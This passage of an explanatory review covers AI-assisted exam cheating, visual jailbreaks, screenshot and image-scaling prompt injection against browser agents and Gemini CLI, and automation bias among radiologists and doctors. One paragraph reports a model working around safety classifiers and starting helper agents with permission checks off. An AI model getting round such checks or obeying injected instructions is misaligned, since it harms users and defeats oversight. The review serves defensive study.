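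Tangermann writes that a student wore the glasses in the final exam, but Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) describes a "controlled test" and says only that the glasses generated the answers. If nobody wore them in a real exam room, the experiment shows that the equipment can answer the questions, but not that a candidate could use it for two or three hours without an invigilator noticing.

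It was also a single exam in a technical subject that language models are good at. But the score was 20 points above the class average, so the model could have done much worse in another subject and still passed. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models.

In summer 2026, HKUST tested two consumer models of AI glasses and six ways of detecting them. It concluded that the most reliable defence for now depends mainly on people: strict bans, invigilators who watch for suspicious behaviour, and physical inspection of frames. Thomas Corbin, an assessment researcher at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that inspection wouldn't be enough because earbuds and other devices can do the same job. He thinks universities should rely less on exams. That may suit university courses better than national licensing, where thousands of candidates need comparable results.

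### Poor photographs are a weak defence

A candidate can't hold an exam paper up to the camera, so the photograph may be slanted, blurred or noisy. In 2025, Urbanski and Peters tested how much this matters in *L(V)LMs Compromising the Integrity of in-Person Exams*. They took 720 questions (396 reading, 324 mathematics) from past SAT exams, which US universities use for admissions. They photographed an exam page to see how the image deteriorated, then digitally degraded images of the questions in a similar way. In the worst condition, the page appeared turned by about 75 degrees, with blur and 5% added noise.

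| Model | Clean, cropped questions | Most degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 82.8% |

Gemini's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a bad camera angle alone offers little protection. GPT-4o's fell more, mainly in mathematics, where it dropped from 92% to 75%. The researchers also showed that basic image software could straighten, sharpen and crop the degraded pictures. A cheat could build these steps into an app.

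The test was easier than a real exam because each page held only one question, and the questions came from published papers that may have been in the models' training data. But both models are now old, so these results probably don't overstate what current models can do.

The best of the small open models in the test, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, scored only about 40% on either set of images. Most of the questions had four options, so this was not far above guessing. At that time, a cheat needed a connection to a large commercial model, and blocking phone signals would have been an effective defence. Signal blocking and radio scanners both become less effective as models that run on a phone improve, because neither can stop or detect a device that works offline.

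### Distorting the questions

A teacher could alter the questions so that models misread them, instead of stopping students from using a camera. Burger, Trotter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap*, tested this with visible distortions, unlike the hidden perturbations in the medical experiments. They warped the images, added grey specks and imitated copying a photocopy several times. The process takes a fraction of a second per image on an ordinary computer, and the teacher doesn't need to know which model a student will use.

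The first experiment used seven circuit problems, entered through the models' ordinary websites. The distortion that imitates a photocopy sometimes reduced accuracy more than the others did, although it looked less severe. Claude Sonnet 4 went from six correct answers to two when only the circuit diagram was distorted this way, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from five to seven when only the text was. With seven problems, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

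A larger test used 80 diagrams of logic circuits and 30 Karnaugh maps, which are grids used to simplify logical expressions. The models answered each question three times, and the table shows how often at least two answers were correct.

| Model | Logic diagrams, clean | Logic diagrams, distorted | Karnaugh maps, clean | Karnaugh maps, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 76% | 90% | 100% |
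| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 15% | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The distortion clearly made the logic diagrams harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 17 fewer right, a drop too large to be explained by chance, but it still answered three-quarters correctly, which would be enough to pass most exams. It got only three more Karnaugh map questions right with the distortion, which is weak evidence that distortion helps a model. The weakest models could hardly solve the undistorted questions, so they were already of little use for cheating.

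These results probably overstate how well the method would work now, because Burger and colleagues didn't test the GPT-5 or Gemini 3 families or any newer models. They also found that some models could solve circuit problems in images too degraded for a person to read. Increasing the distortion may therefore stop students from reading a question before it stops a model from solving it. The researchers call distortion a stopgap and recommend redesigning assessments.

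### The cost to students with poor sight

Burger and colleagues judged whether the images were still legible themselves and did not test them on students. They acknowledge that distorted questions may cause problems for people who have impaired vision or use assistive technology, but they did not measure these problems.

The distortions could do substantial harm to students with poor sight by removing features they depend on, such as sharp edges and strong contrast. Magnifying the page would enlarge the specks and bent lines too. A student might eventually read the question correctly but run out of time for the rest of the exam. Headaches or tired eyes could also lower the marks of students who have no official diagnosis and so no right to a clean copy.

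A school could give clean copies to students who need them, but a candidate with smart glasses could still photograph one for a model to read. A text version for a screen reader would be even easier for a model to use. The school would have to supervise these students more closely, which would burden them because of their disability. Some blind and low-vision people also use camera glasses as a daily aid, so a ban on glasses affects them more than others.

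*SEOYUN* (Kwon, 2026) proposes printing a notice on the exam page to make a model refuse to answer. This uses prompt injection as a defence, as in *Leave My Images Alone*, which proposes it to protect personal photographs. Kwon argues that low-vision candidates must not be disproportionately burdened. The method has not yet been tested on models or people.

Kwon does show why tiny print is unlikely to solve the problem. The smallest detail a person with normal sight can make out at distance d is roughly d × tan α, where α is one sixtieth of a degree. At 350 millimetres, this is about 0.10 millimetres. For a camera with a field of view θ and N pixels across the image, each pixel covers:

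2d × tan(θ/2) / N

If the camera has a 100-degree field of view and the image is 4,032 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.21 millimetres of the page. If the software shrinks the image to 1,536 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.54 millimetres. The camera therefore captures less detail than the eye, so print small enough for a candidate to miss would usually be too small for the model to read. The notice would have to be visible, and a screen reader might read it aloud with every question.

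A cheat could crop out the notice or use a model that ignores it. The defence would also weaken as developers made models better at resisting injected instructions, which graders and hospitals need them to do. Even a refusal might not help, because a model could decline the request and still reveal the answer. Kwon therefore recommends counting how often the model reveals the correct answer instead of how often it refuses.

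As an alternative, Kwon suggests a registered exam marker that AI companies would agree to recognise during the exam. It would need exceptions for accessibility, and it wouldn't affect models running on a student's own device. Someone could also misuse the marker to stop others getting help with ordinary documents.

*PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026) proposes an exam paper that people can read only through polarised glasses issued by the exam authority. Every candidate would have to wear these glasses, with prescription inserts if needed, so nobody could wear their own smart glasses. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and finding out whether the glasses are comfortable to read through for a whole exam would take trials with real candidates.

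### Which harms can schools undo?

Appeals work best for grades that are too low, because the student has a reason to complain. A student who got full marks by using a hidden command has no reason to appeal, and classmates don't know about the command. An applicant who loses a university place to that student may never find out why.

If one student discovers a command that works on any question, it could also spread quickly to thousands of others whose schools use the same grading model. The total harm then depends less on how much one grade rises than on how long the school takes to notice. The evidence usually survives, and a school that has kept the original scripts can search them for the command once it learns about the trick, then mark the affected answers again.

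Answers from smart glasses leave no such trace. The candidate writes them by hand, and they may look just like an honest student's work. Kwon emphasises that an unusually high score isn't proof of cheating, and acting on suspicion alone could ruin an innocent candidate's career. Unless the authorities catch the candidate with the device, they may be unable to correct the result later.

Cheating matters most in licensing exams. A practical test may expose someone who lacks the necessary skills, but a written exam often checks knowledge that a practical test can't cover, such as how to respond to a rare emergency. Someone who cheated on the written exam might work for years before anyone noticed that they lacked this knowledge.

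## Experiments on general assistants and agents that read the screen

The assistant that answers exam questions through smart glasses is often a general one that people also ask about recipes, contracts and rashes. Its developer trains it to refuse some requests, but a user can try to get around those refusals with a picture. Newer assistants also operate browsers and email accounts, so a stranger who controls part of what appears on the screen may be able to direct them. Researchers have tested both kinds of attack and measured how much a model can infer about a person from a photograph.

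### Harmful requests in pictures

Azulay and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing whether models refuse to do harm. They disguised the requests in four ways:

- In the cipher, a row of symbols replaces the words of the request, and a second picture gives the meaning of each symbol.
- In object replacement, something harmless, such as a banana, takes the place of a dangerous object in a realistic scene. The model has to work out what belongs there.
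- In word replacement, a harmless word takes the place of a harmful one on a book cover or sign, while the design still hints at the original.
- In the riddle, the model solves several innocent-looking picture analogies whose answers together complete the request.

Each disguise also had a text version, and both kinds of replacement share the same one. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one try produced a full, usable answer.

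| Model | Cipher, text | Cipher, images | Replacement, text | Objects replaced in images | Words replaced in images | Riddle, text | Riddle, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | – | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
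| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

The image version of an attack succeeded more often than the text version in only 11 of the 23 comparisons. Riddles always worked better as text, probably because the picture riddles were harder to solve. But a model's resistance to text attacks did not reliably predict its resistance to image attacks. The replacements succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 19% of the time in text and almost half the time in pictures. A developer that tested the model only with text would have missed most of that weakness.

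When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given five tries per request, the cipher succeeded for 40.9% of requests in pictures and 10.7% in text. With a single try, the absolute risk was much lower, at 15.1% in pictures and 4.4% in text. The percentages match a set of 159 requests. If that is the number, the picture cipher got 65 answers from Haiku in five tries and the text cipher got 17, a difference far too large to be chance. For GPT-5.2, the counts would be 13 and 9, which could easily differ by chance.

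The riddle figures are less comparable with the rest because the researchers counted a success if any combination of candidate riddles worked. With three candidates for each of up to four concepts, there were up to 81 combinations.

Azulay and colleagues also tested older attacks under the same conditions. One of them, FigStep, puts the harmful request into an image as typed text. It succeeded for 45.9% of requests against Haiku, slightly more than the new cipher, and for 33.0% with a single try. Against GPT-5.2 it succeeded for 3.8%. The paper's claim that its methods outperform earlier ones therefore doesn't hold for every model, and an attacker targeting Haiku could have used a simpler method.

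These rates don't measure how much damage the answers could do. One of GPT-5.2's failures was a list of tools for collecting email addresses from websites and one of Gemini 3 Flash's was a plan for getting a bomb past airport security, yet each counts as one successful attack. All three AI judges agreed in 84% of evaluations, but they assessed whether an answer was clear and usable, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

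### Why refusals may not carry over

Most defences are designed for harmful requests that arrive as text. Refusal training on text can teach a model to refuse certain wording without teaching it to recognise the same intention in a picture. The language model receives the picture as a different set of vectors, which it may combine into a dangerous meaning that its refusal training did not cover.

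Azulay and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence for this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model than the six in the main test. They translated the model's internal state at each layer into the words it favoured. When a harmless object took the place of a dangerous one, the dangerous word still ranked high in the layers that handle meaning, and the harmless word's rank recovered only in the last layer. The internal activity associated with refusal was also much weaker for the altered pictures than for openly harmful ones. They suggest that the model works out the dangerous meaning after the point where it would normally decide to refuse.

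Many attacks failed because the model misunderstood the puzzle, so better vision could make them more effective. That is a reason to repeat the tests on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its vision has improved. But a more capable model isn't always easier to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 14.5% of the picture ciphers, while the lighter Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.5%, probably more because of differences in safety training than in vision.

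A filter that checks the assistant's answers does not need to recognise every disguised request, because harmful advice comes out as ordinary text however the request was made. A small filter model flagged most of the harmful answers to the picture cipher and rarely flagged refusals. Such a filter would suit an assistant for pupils, where the worst outcomes include advice on self-harm or violence. It would do less against a hijacked agent, because an email with a calendar attached does not look dangerous.

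### From a screenshot to an unauthorised action

An agent can follow instructions from someone its user doesn't know. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser.

The attacker puts instructions on a web page in pale blue text on a yellow background, so that a person can hardly see them. The user takes a screenshot of the page and asks Comet's assistant about it. The software passes the faint text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's question. The model then follows the instructions using the browser's tools, which let it open other pages and act on them. The attacker needs only a page, or a space on someone else's page, and a user who asks about it.

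Chaikin and Sahib think Comet may first use text recognition to convert the screenshot to text, but they couldn't confirm this because the browser's code isn't public. If so, Comet would lose any protection that comes from processing the screenshot as an image, as would a grading system that transcribes a pupil's handwriting before marking it.

Another browser, Fellou, resisted instructions in hidden text to some extent but followed those in visible text. For the attack to work, the user only had to tell the assistant to go to the page, because the browser sent the page's contents to the model on arrival. A careful user might have spotted the malicious text, but only after the model had received it.

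These demonstrations show that the attacks could work, but not how often they would. Brave also has a commercial interest in its rivals' flaws. Chaikin and Sahib write in *Agentic Browser Security* that the company is developing its own assistant, which is meant to book flights as well as summarise pages about them.

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail through the browser's assistant. Perplexity therefore knew about this type of attack before it released Comet, and outside researchers still found new versions afterwards.

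PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity fixed a flaw Brave had disclosed in August 2025 and credited Brave with helping. Brave reported the screenshot attack on 1 October and published the details on 21 October. The next day, Perplexity's security team called malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem.

Fixing flaws one at a time leaves attackers free to look for another wording or another route. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, Schneier (2025) discusses another attack on Comet. Researchers at the security company LayerX got the assistant to collect data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, encode it and send it out, and Perplexity's checks didn't catch the attack. Like David C, Schneier regards the weakness as a basic property of current language models. Later test results suggest that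 this view overestimates how often attacks succeed, but it explains why the same kind of flaw kept coming back.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures in which readable instructions appear only after software shrinks them. Many products shrink large images before sending them to the model, so the model can receive text that, unlike faint text, is absent from the picture the user sees.

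Shrinking software has to calculate one new pixel from several old ones. A common method, bicubic interpolation, uses a block of 16:

v = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₆p₁₆

Here v is the brightness of the new pixel, each p is the brightness of an old one, and each w is the weight the method gives it. The weights add up to 1. In one standard version that reduces a picture to a quarter of its width, each of the four middle pixels has a weight of about 0.32, while the other twelve together have a small negative weight. If an attacker brightens only the middle four by 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, the new pixel becomes about 51 levels brighter, although the average brightness of the block rises by only 10. An attacker who repeats this across a dark area can brighten the background in the smaller picture enough to reveal letters that were almost invisible at full size.

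The attacker has to know how the product shrinks images, since different programs use different weights. Trail of Bits worked this out by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and circles and examining the distortions. It then demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini web interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on several products for developers and businesses.

The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a version of Gemini that runs in a computer's command window, connected to other apps through the service Zapier. When the user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, text hidden in it made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without a permission prompt.

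According to AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, Google replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user had to override safety settings first. Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which approved every action automatically. Both accounts can be right, because someone who followed the standard Zapier set-up could lose a protection that Google had switched on, perhaps without realising it.

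Shrinking the image had the opposite effect in the skin experiment by Paul, Shovo and colleagues, where it made a visible false label too small to have much influence. A hospital therefore can't treat resizing as a defence. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead, or showing users exactly what the model will receive. A preview would help a patient who uploads one photograph, but it would be much less useful with an agent that takes dozens of screenshots during a single task.

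### Changing the task without any words

An attacker can also manipulate a model without putting readable text in the image. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, altered pixels so that a model carried out a different task from the one the user had typed. Their attack aims to change how the model interprets the user's question, whereas earlier pixel attacks mostly changed what the model perceived in the picture.

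The researchers looked for the layers where a model combines the picture with the question. They gave a model pictures of animals and trained a simple classifier at each layer to name the animal from the model's internal state. When they varied the question, some layers changed little if it was only reworded but changed clearly if it asked for something else. In one version of the open model MiniGPT-4, these were layers 13 to 15, near the middle. The attack focuses on such layers and makes its largest changes near the most important part of the image.

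Yang and colleagues report that the attack made models carry out the attacker's task 66% of the time, compared with an average of about 17% for four earlier methods. They prepared the images on public models, without access to the target models, but they assume the attacker knows the original image and the user's exact question in advance. Someone who plants a picture on a web page would seldom know what the user will ask. The question is easier to predict when an institution sends the same prompt with every file, as a clinic might with scans or a recruiter with CVs.

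*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for images with hidden instructions that uses two checks. The first separates the broad shapes in a picture from its fine detail and looks for an unusual balance between them. The second covers random parts of the image, measures how much the encoder's output changes, and compares the result with a small set of known malicious images. The first check works on any image file, but the second needs access to the encoder, so customers of a closed commercial model would have to rely on its developer to run it. An ordinary printed sign might also pass the first check, because its pixels are not unusual.

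### Signs in front of a camera

An attacker can target a model that gets its images from a live camera by putting a printed sign where the camera will pass, without touching a file or a web page. *CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2025) tested misleading signs on VLM systems that choose landing places for drones, drive cars and track objects from the air, and on a small robotic vehicle. The signs could make the systems choose the wrong action for the scene, such as moving ahead when they should have stopped.

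In a vehicle, there are fewer steps between reading text and acting on it than in a browser. The camera photographs the sign, the model uses its words in deciding what to do next, and the vehicle's controls carry out the decision. A driver would probably recognise a handmade sign as a prank. A model that has learned to obey road signs can't ignore all text in the street, so it has to distinguish the signs meant to direct it from those that aren't.

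The same sign does much less harm if it causes a phone assistant to describe a street wrongly to a sighted user, who can look up and notice the mistake. A blind user who relies on the description to cross the road can't check it that way, so the risk is closer to the robot's than to that of ordinary phone use.

### Permissions and the size of the harm

The harm in the Gemini CLI attack depended on the model having permission both to read the calendar and to send email. Without calendar access, it would have had no appointments to steal, and without email or another way to send data out, it could have read them but not passed them on. The hidden text would still have misled the model in either case.

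Browser agents have unusually broad access because they act with the user's own permissions. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading the user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this policy gives no protection here, since the agent opens the second site as the logged-in user. A comment on a forum could direct the agent to a bank's or healthcare provider's site. A patient who had left a hospital portal open might have their medical history stolen after asking the agent about a picture on an unrelated page, and a teacher logged in to a school's records might expose those of a whole class.

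Several recommended defences therefore don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Trail of Bits advises that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Chaikin and Sahib want browsers to separate agents from ordinary browsing, so that an agent doesn't start with access to every account the user has open. These measures make the agent less convenient, since much of its appeal is that it can use those accounts without asking.

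Limits on permissions also have to hold when the agent itself tries to get around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes rare cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and they involved no attacker, since the model was trying to finish the user's task. An attacker who had changed the task could benefit from the same persistence, so the software around the model should enforce the limits.

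### Injection results for recent models

Anthropic's published results improved sharply during 2026. The table's figures for computer use come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the company's tests from April, and are for models with extended thinking on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the later figures, from a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

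| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The two halves of the table measure different things, so Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't show that it is weaker than Mythos Preview. Within the first half, the improvement is about fortyfold. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate test of browser use with 129 scenarios. Anthropic lists coding, computer use and browser use as the areas where Opus 5's resistance to injection improved most over Opus 4.8.

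Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and they can study a published defence. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they can be repeated. In another benchmark in the April notes, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. Mythos Preview was the most resistant of the 14 models compared. Some Gemini models were the least resistant, with attacks succeeding up to 75.6% of the time after 100 attempts. Those results predate Gemini 4, but they show how much an organisation's exposure could depend on which model it had bought.

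None of these rates separately measures attacks that place instructions in images. The computer-use tests are the most relevant, since such agents normally work from screenshots. A browser agent may receive a page as text, as an image or as both, so the combined rate could be low even if the agent is vulnerable to instructions in one of these formats.

Resistance to injection doesn't guarantee resistance to a dishonest user. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, Anthropic calls it the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. The card also reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. That could matter for injection too, because a planted instruction can claim to have the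 user's approval. The newer Fable 5.2 has its own system card, and Mowshowitz (2026) covers prompt injection in agents in a section of his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Finding places and people in photographs

The person at risk may not be using an assistant. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs of people in everyday surroundings. The model located 60% of the photographs to within a mile. With so few photographs, the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 72%. Street layouts and front-yard design were among the most useful clues, and o3 became less accurate when the researchers covered such features.

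Locating a photograph to within a mile isn't enough to find someone's home in a city, but a stalker usually knows more than a single photograph shows. If a violent former partner knows what kind of work the person does or which school their child would need, learning the neighbourhood could be enough to find them. o3 was released in April 2025, so current models can probably locate photographs at least as accurately when they don't refuse.

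Whether a model will identify where a photograph was taken depends on how its developer separates locating places from locating people. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. It also named emergency response as a good use for identifying locations. Refusing all requests to locate photographs would block that use, along with harmless questions about old holiday pictures. But a picture of a street doesn't show whether the user once lived there or is looking for someone who has just moved in.

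OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, its first widely available model with image input, reported in 2023 that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. Such refusals protect bystanders only from that model. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's smart glasses to a public face-search engine. The search engine found other pictures of a stranger, a language model extracted the name from the pages where those pictures appeared, and ordinary people-search sites supplied details such as a home address. Forbidding the language model to recognise faces wouldn't have prevented this, because it never had to recognise one.

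## Studies of whether people catch a manipulated image or answer

The usual safeguard proposed against these attacks is human review, by a radiologist who signs the report, a teacher who checks the marks or a user who approves an agent's next step. How hard it is for the reviewer to catch the error depends on what the attacker changed. If the attacker forged the scan, the doctor has to recognise that the anatomy in it is false. If hidden text or altered pixels misled only the model, the doctor can still see the real evidence. The danger then is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own evidence contradicts it.

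### Forged scans and X-rays

Mirsky and colleagues tested forged lung scans on radiologists in *CT-GAN* (2019). Their software cut a small cube out of a CT scan, and a neural network filled the gap with a tumour or healthy tissue that matched the surrounding anatomy. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the software had altered 60 of them.

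The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans. But they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans whose tumours the software had removed. An AI system for lung cancer screening also found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removed ones, so a hospital that used it to check its radiologists' readings of the altered scans would usually have got the same wrong diagnosis from both.

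The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to pick out the forgeries in 20 more scans. By the paper's count, the attack's success rate for added tumours fell from 99% to 70%. The warning hardly helped with removed tumours. The radiologists recognised only 2 of the 30 removals they judged, probably because a good removal leaves nothing abnormal to find. Cruder forgeries, in which the software pasted a ready-made tumour into the scan, were easier to spot. One radiologist recognised all ten of these but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

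The paper argues that including more radiologists probably wouldn't have changed the results, because these three agreed so closely. Their agreement is weak evidence about specialists with 20 years of experience.

A larger study, from March 2026, used X-rays generated entirely by AI. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. They first rated the technical quality of a mix of real and ChatGPT-generated X-rays. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% (presumably 7 of the 17) mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew about the fakes, they told real from synthetic 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92% and didn't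 rise with years of experience.

Accuracy of 75% is of little practical use when forgeries are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 X-rays are fake and a radiologist judges both kinds correctly 75% of the time. The radiologist would catch seven or eight fakes but also wrongly flag about 2,500 genuine X-rays. The study's images also came from older generators, which often made bones too smooth and lungs too symmetrical. Newer generators may not make these mistakes.

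### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

When a tumour is still visible in the scan, catching a wrong AI answer depends on how carefully people look after seeing that answer. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by radiologists' level of experience.

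| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with no suggestion. Also, few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But the ten correct suggestions at the start are realistic for an attack, because a compromised tool could work properly for months before giving the false answer the attacker wanted.

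In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% without the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

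This suggests that an attacker would find it easier to hide a cancer than to invent one. The study can't confirm this, because the AI-assisted reading always came second. If the readers had become less willing to call women back for tests by the second reading, they would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women.

In the mammogram study closest to an attack, Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan falsified some of the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. Radiologists who saw a false rating before making their own decision followed it in 36% of cases. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first reading for the false one in 34%.

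Heatmaps, which highlight the areas that most influenced the AI, cut both figures to about half, but they may help less against a real attack. The radiologists did the readings with heatmaps last, so they may have improved with practice. The researchers also appear to have changed only the rating, so the unaltered heatmap could contradict it. An attacker who altered the image could distort both the rating and the heatmap.

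### Doctors advised by ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

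Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Even that may understate the effect on doctors who read the bad advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors consulted ChatGPT.

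Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't measure how much it helped, but a large problem remained after 20 hours of training.

A more specific warning worked better than none in a second trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also received a note about ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

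The traffic light averaged the judgements of three models from different families. It could therefore catch an error that only ChatGPT made, but a false label on a scan might mislead all three models and turn the light green. Both trials used written cases, so neither tested this.

AI advice also helps people, so telling doctors to ignore it isn't a sensible defence. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, accuracy improved for 65 students after they used AI and worsened for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently couldn't tell whether its influence was good or bad.

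Some evidence suggests that doctors in real clinics don't simply copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help and others didn't. Researchers who tried to tell the two groups' notes apart did little better than chance. The trial is closer to ordinary practice than the experiments above, but it didn't expose doctors to deliberately false assessments.

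### How a deliberate error differs from a random one

Doctors would notice some of a model's own mistakes because they are absurd or occur on easy cases, but an attacker can avoid both kinds. The false ratings in Milan were only one category off, and an attacker with access to many scans could alter only those that doctors would find difficult. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. It also describes clinicians who followed bad advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had warned them the system was unreliable.

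*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Checking a claim that a lung is clear takes longer than checking a claim that one spot is cancer, because the doctor has to search the whole lung. This gives an attacker another reason to remove findings instead of adding them.

Attackers can also repeat an error that works. Putting the same false label on 100 scans could produce 100 similar mistakes, whereas random mistakes would be more scattered. This repetition might reveal the attack, but only if somebody compares the AI's answers with later biopsies or diagnoses, since a doctor who reads one scan at a time may never see the pattern.

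### Teachers and AI grades

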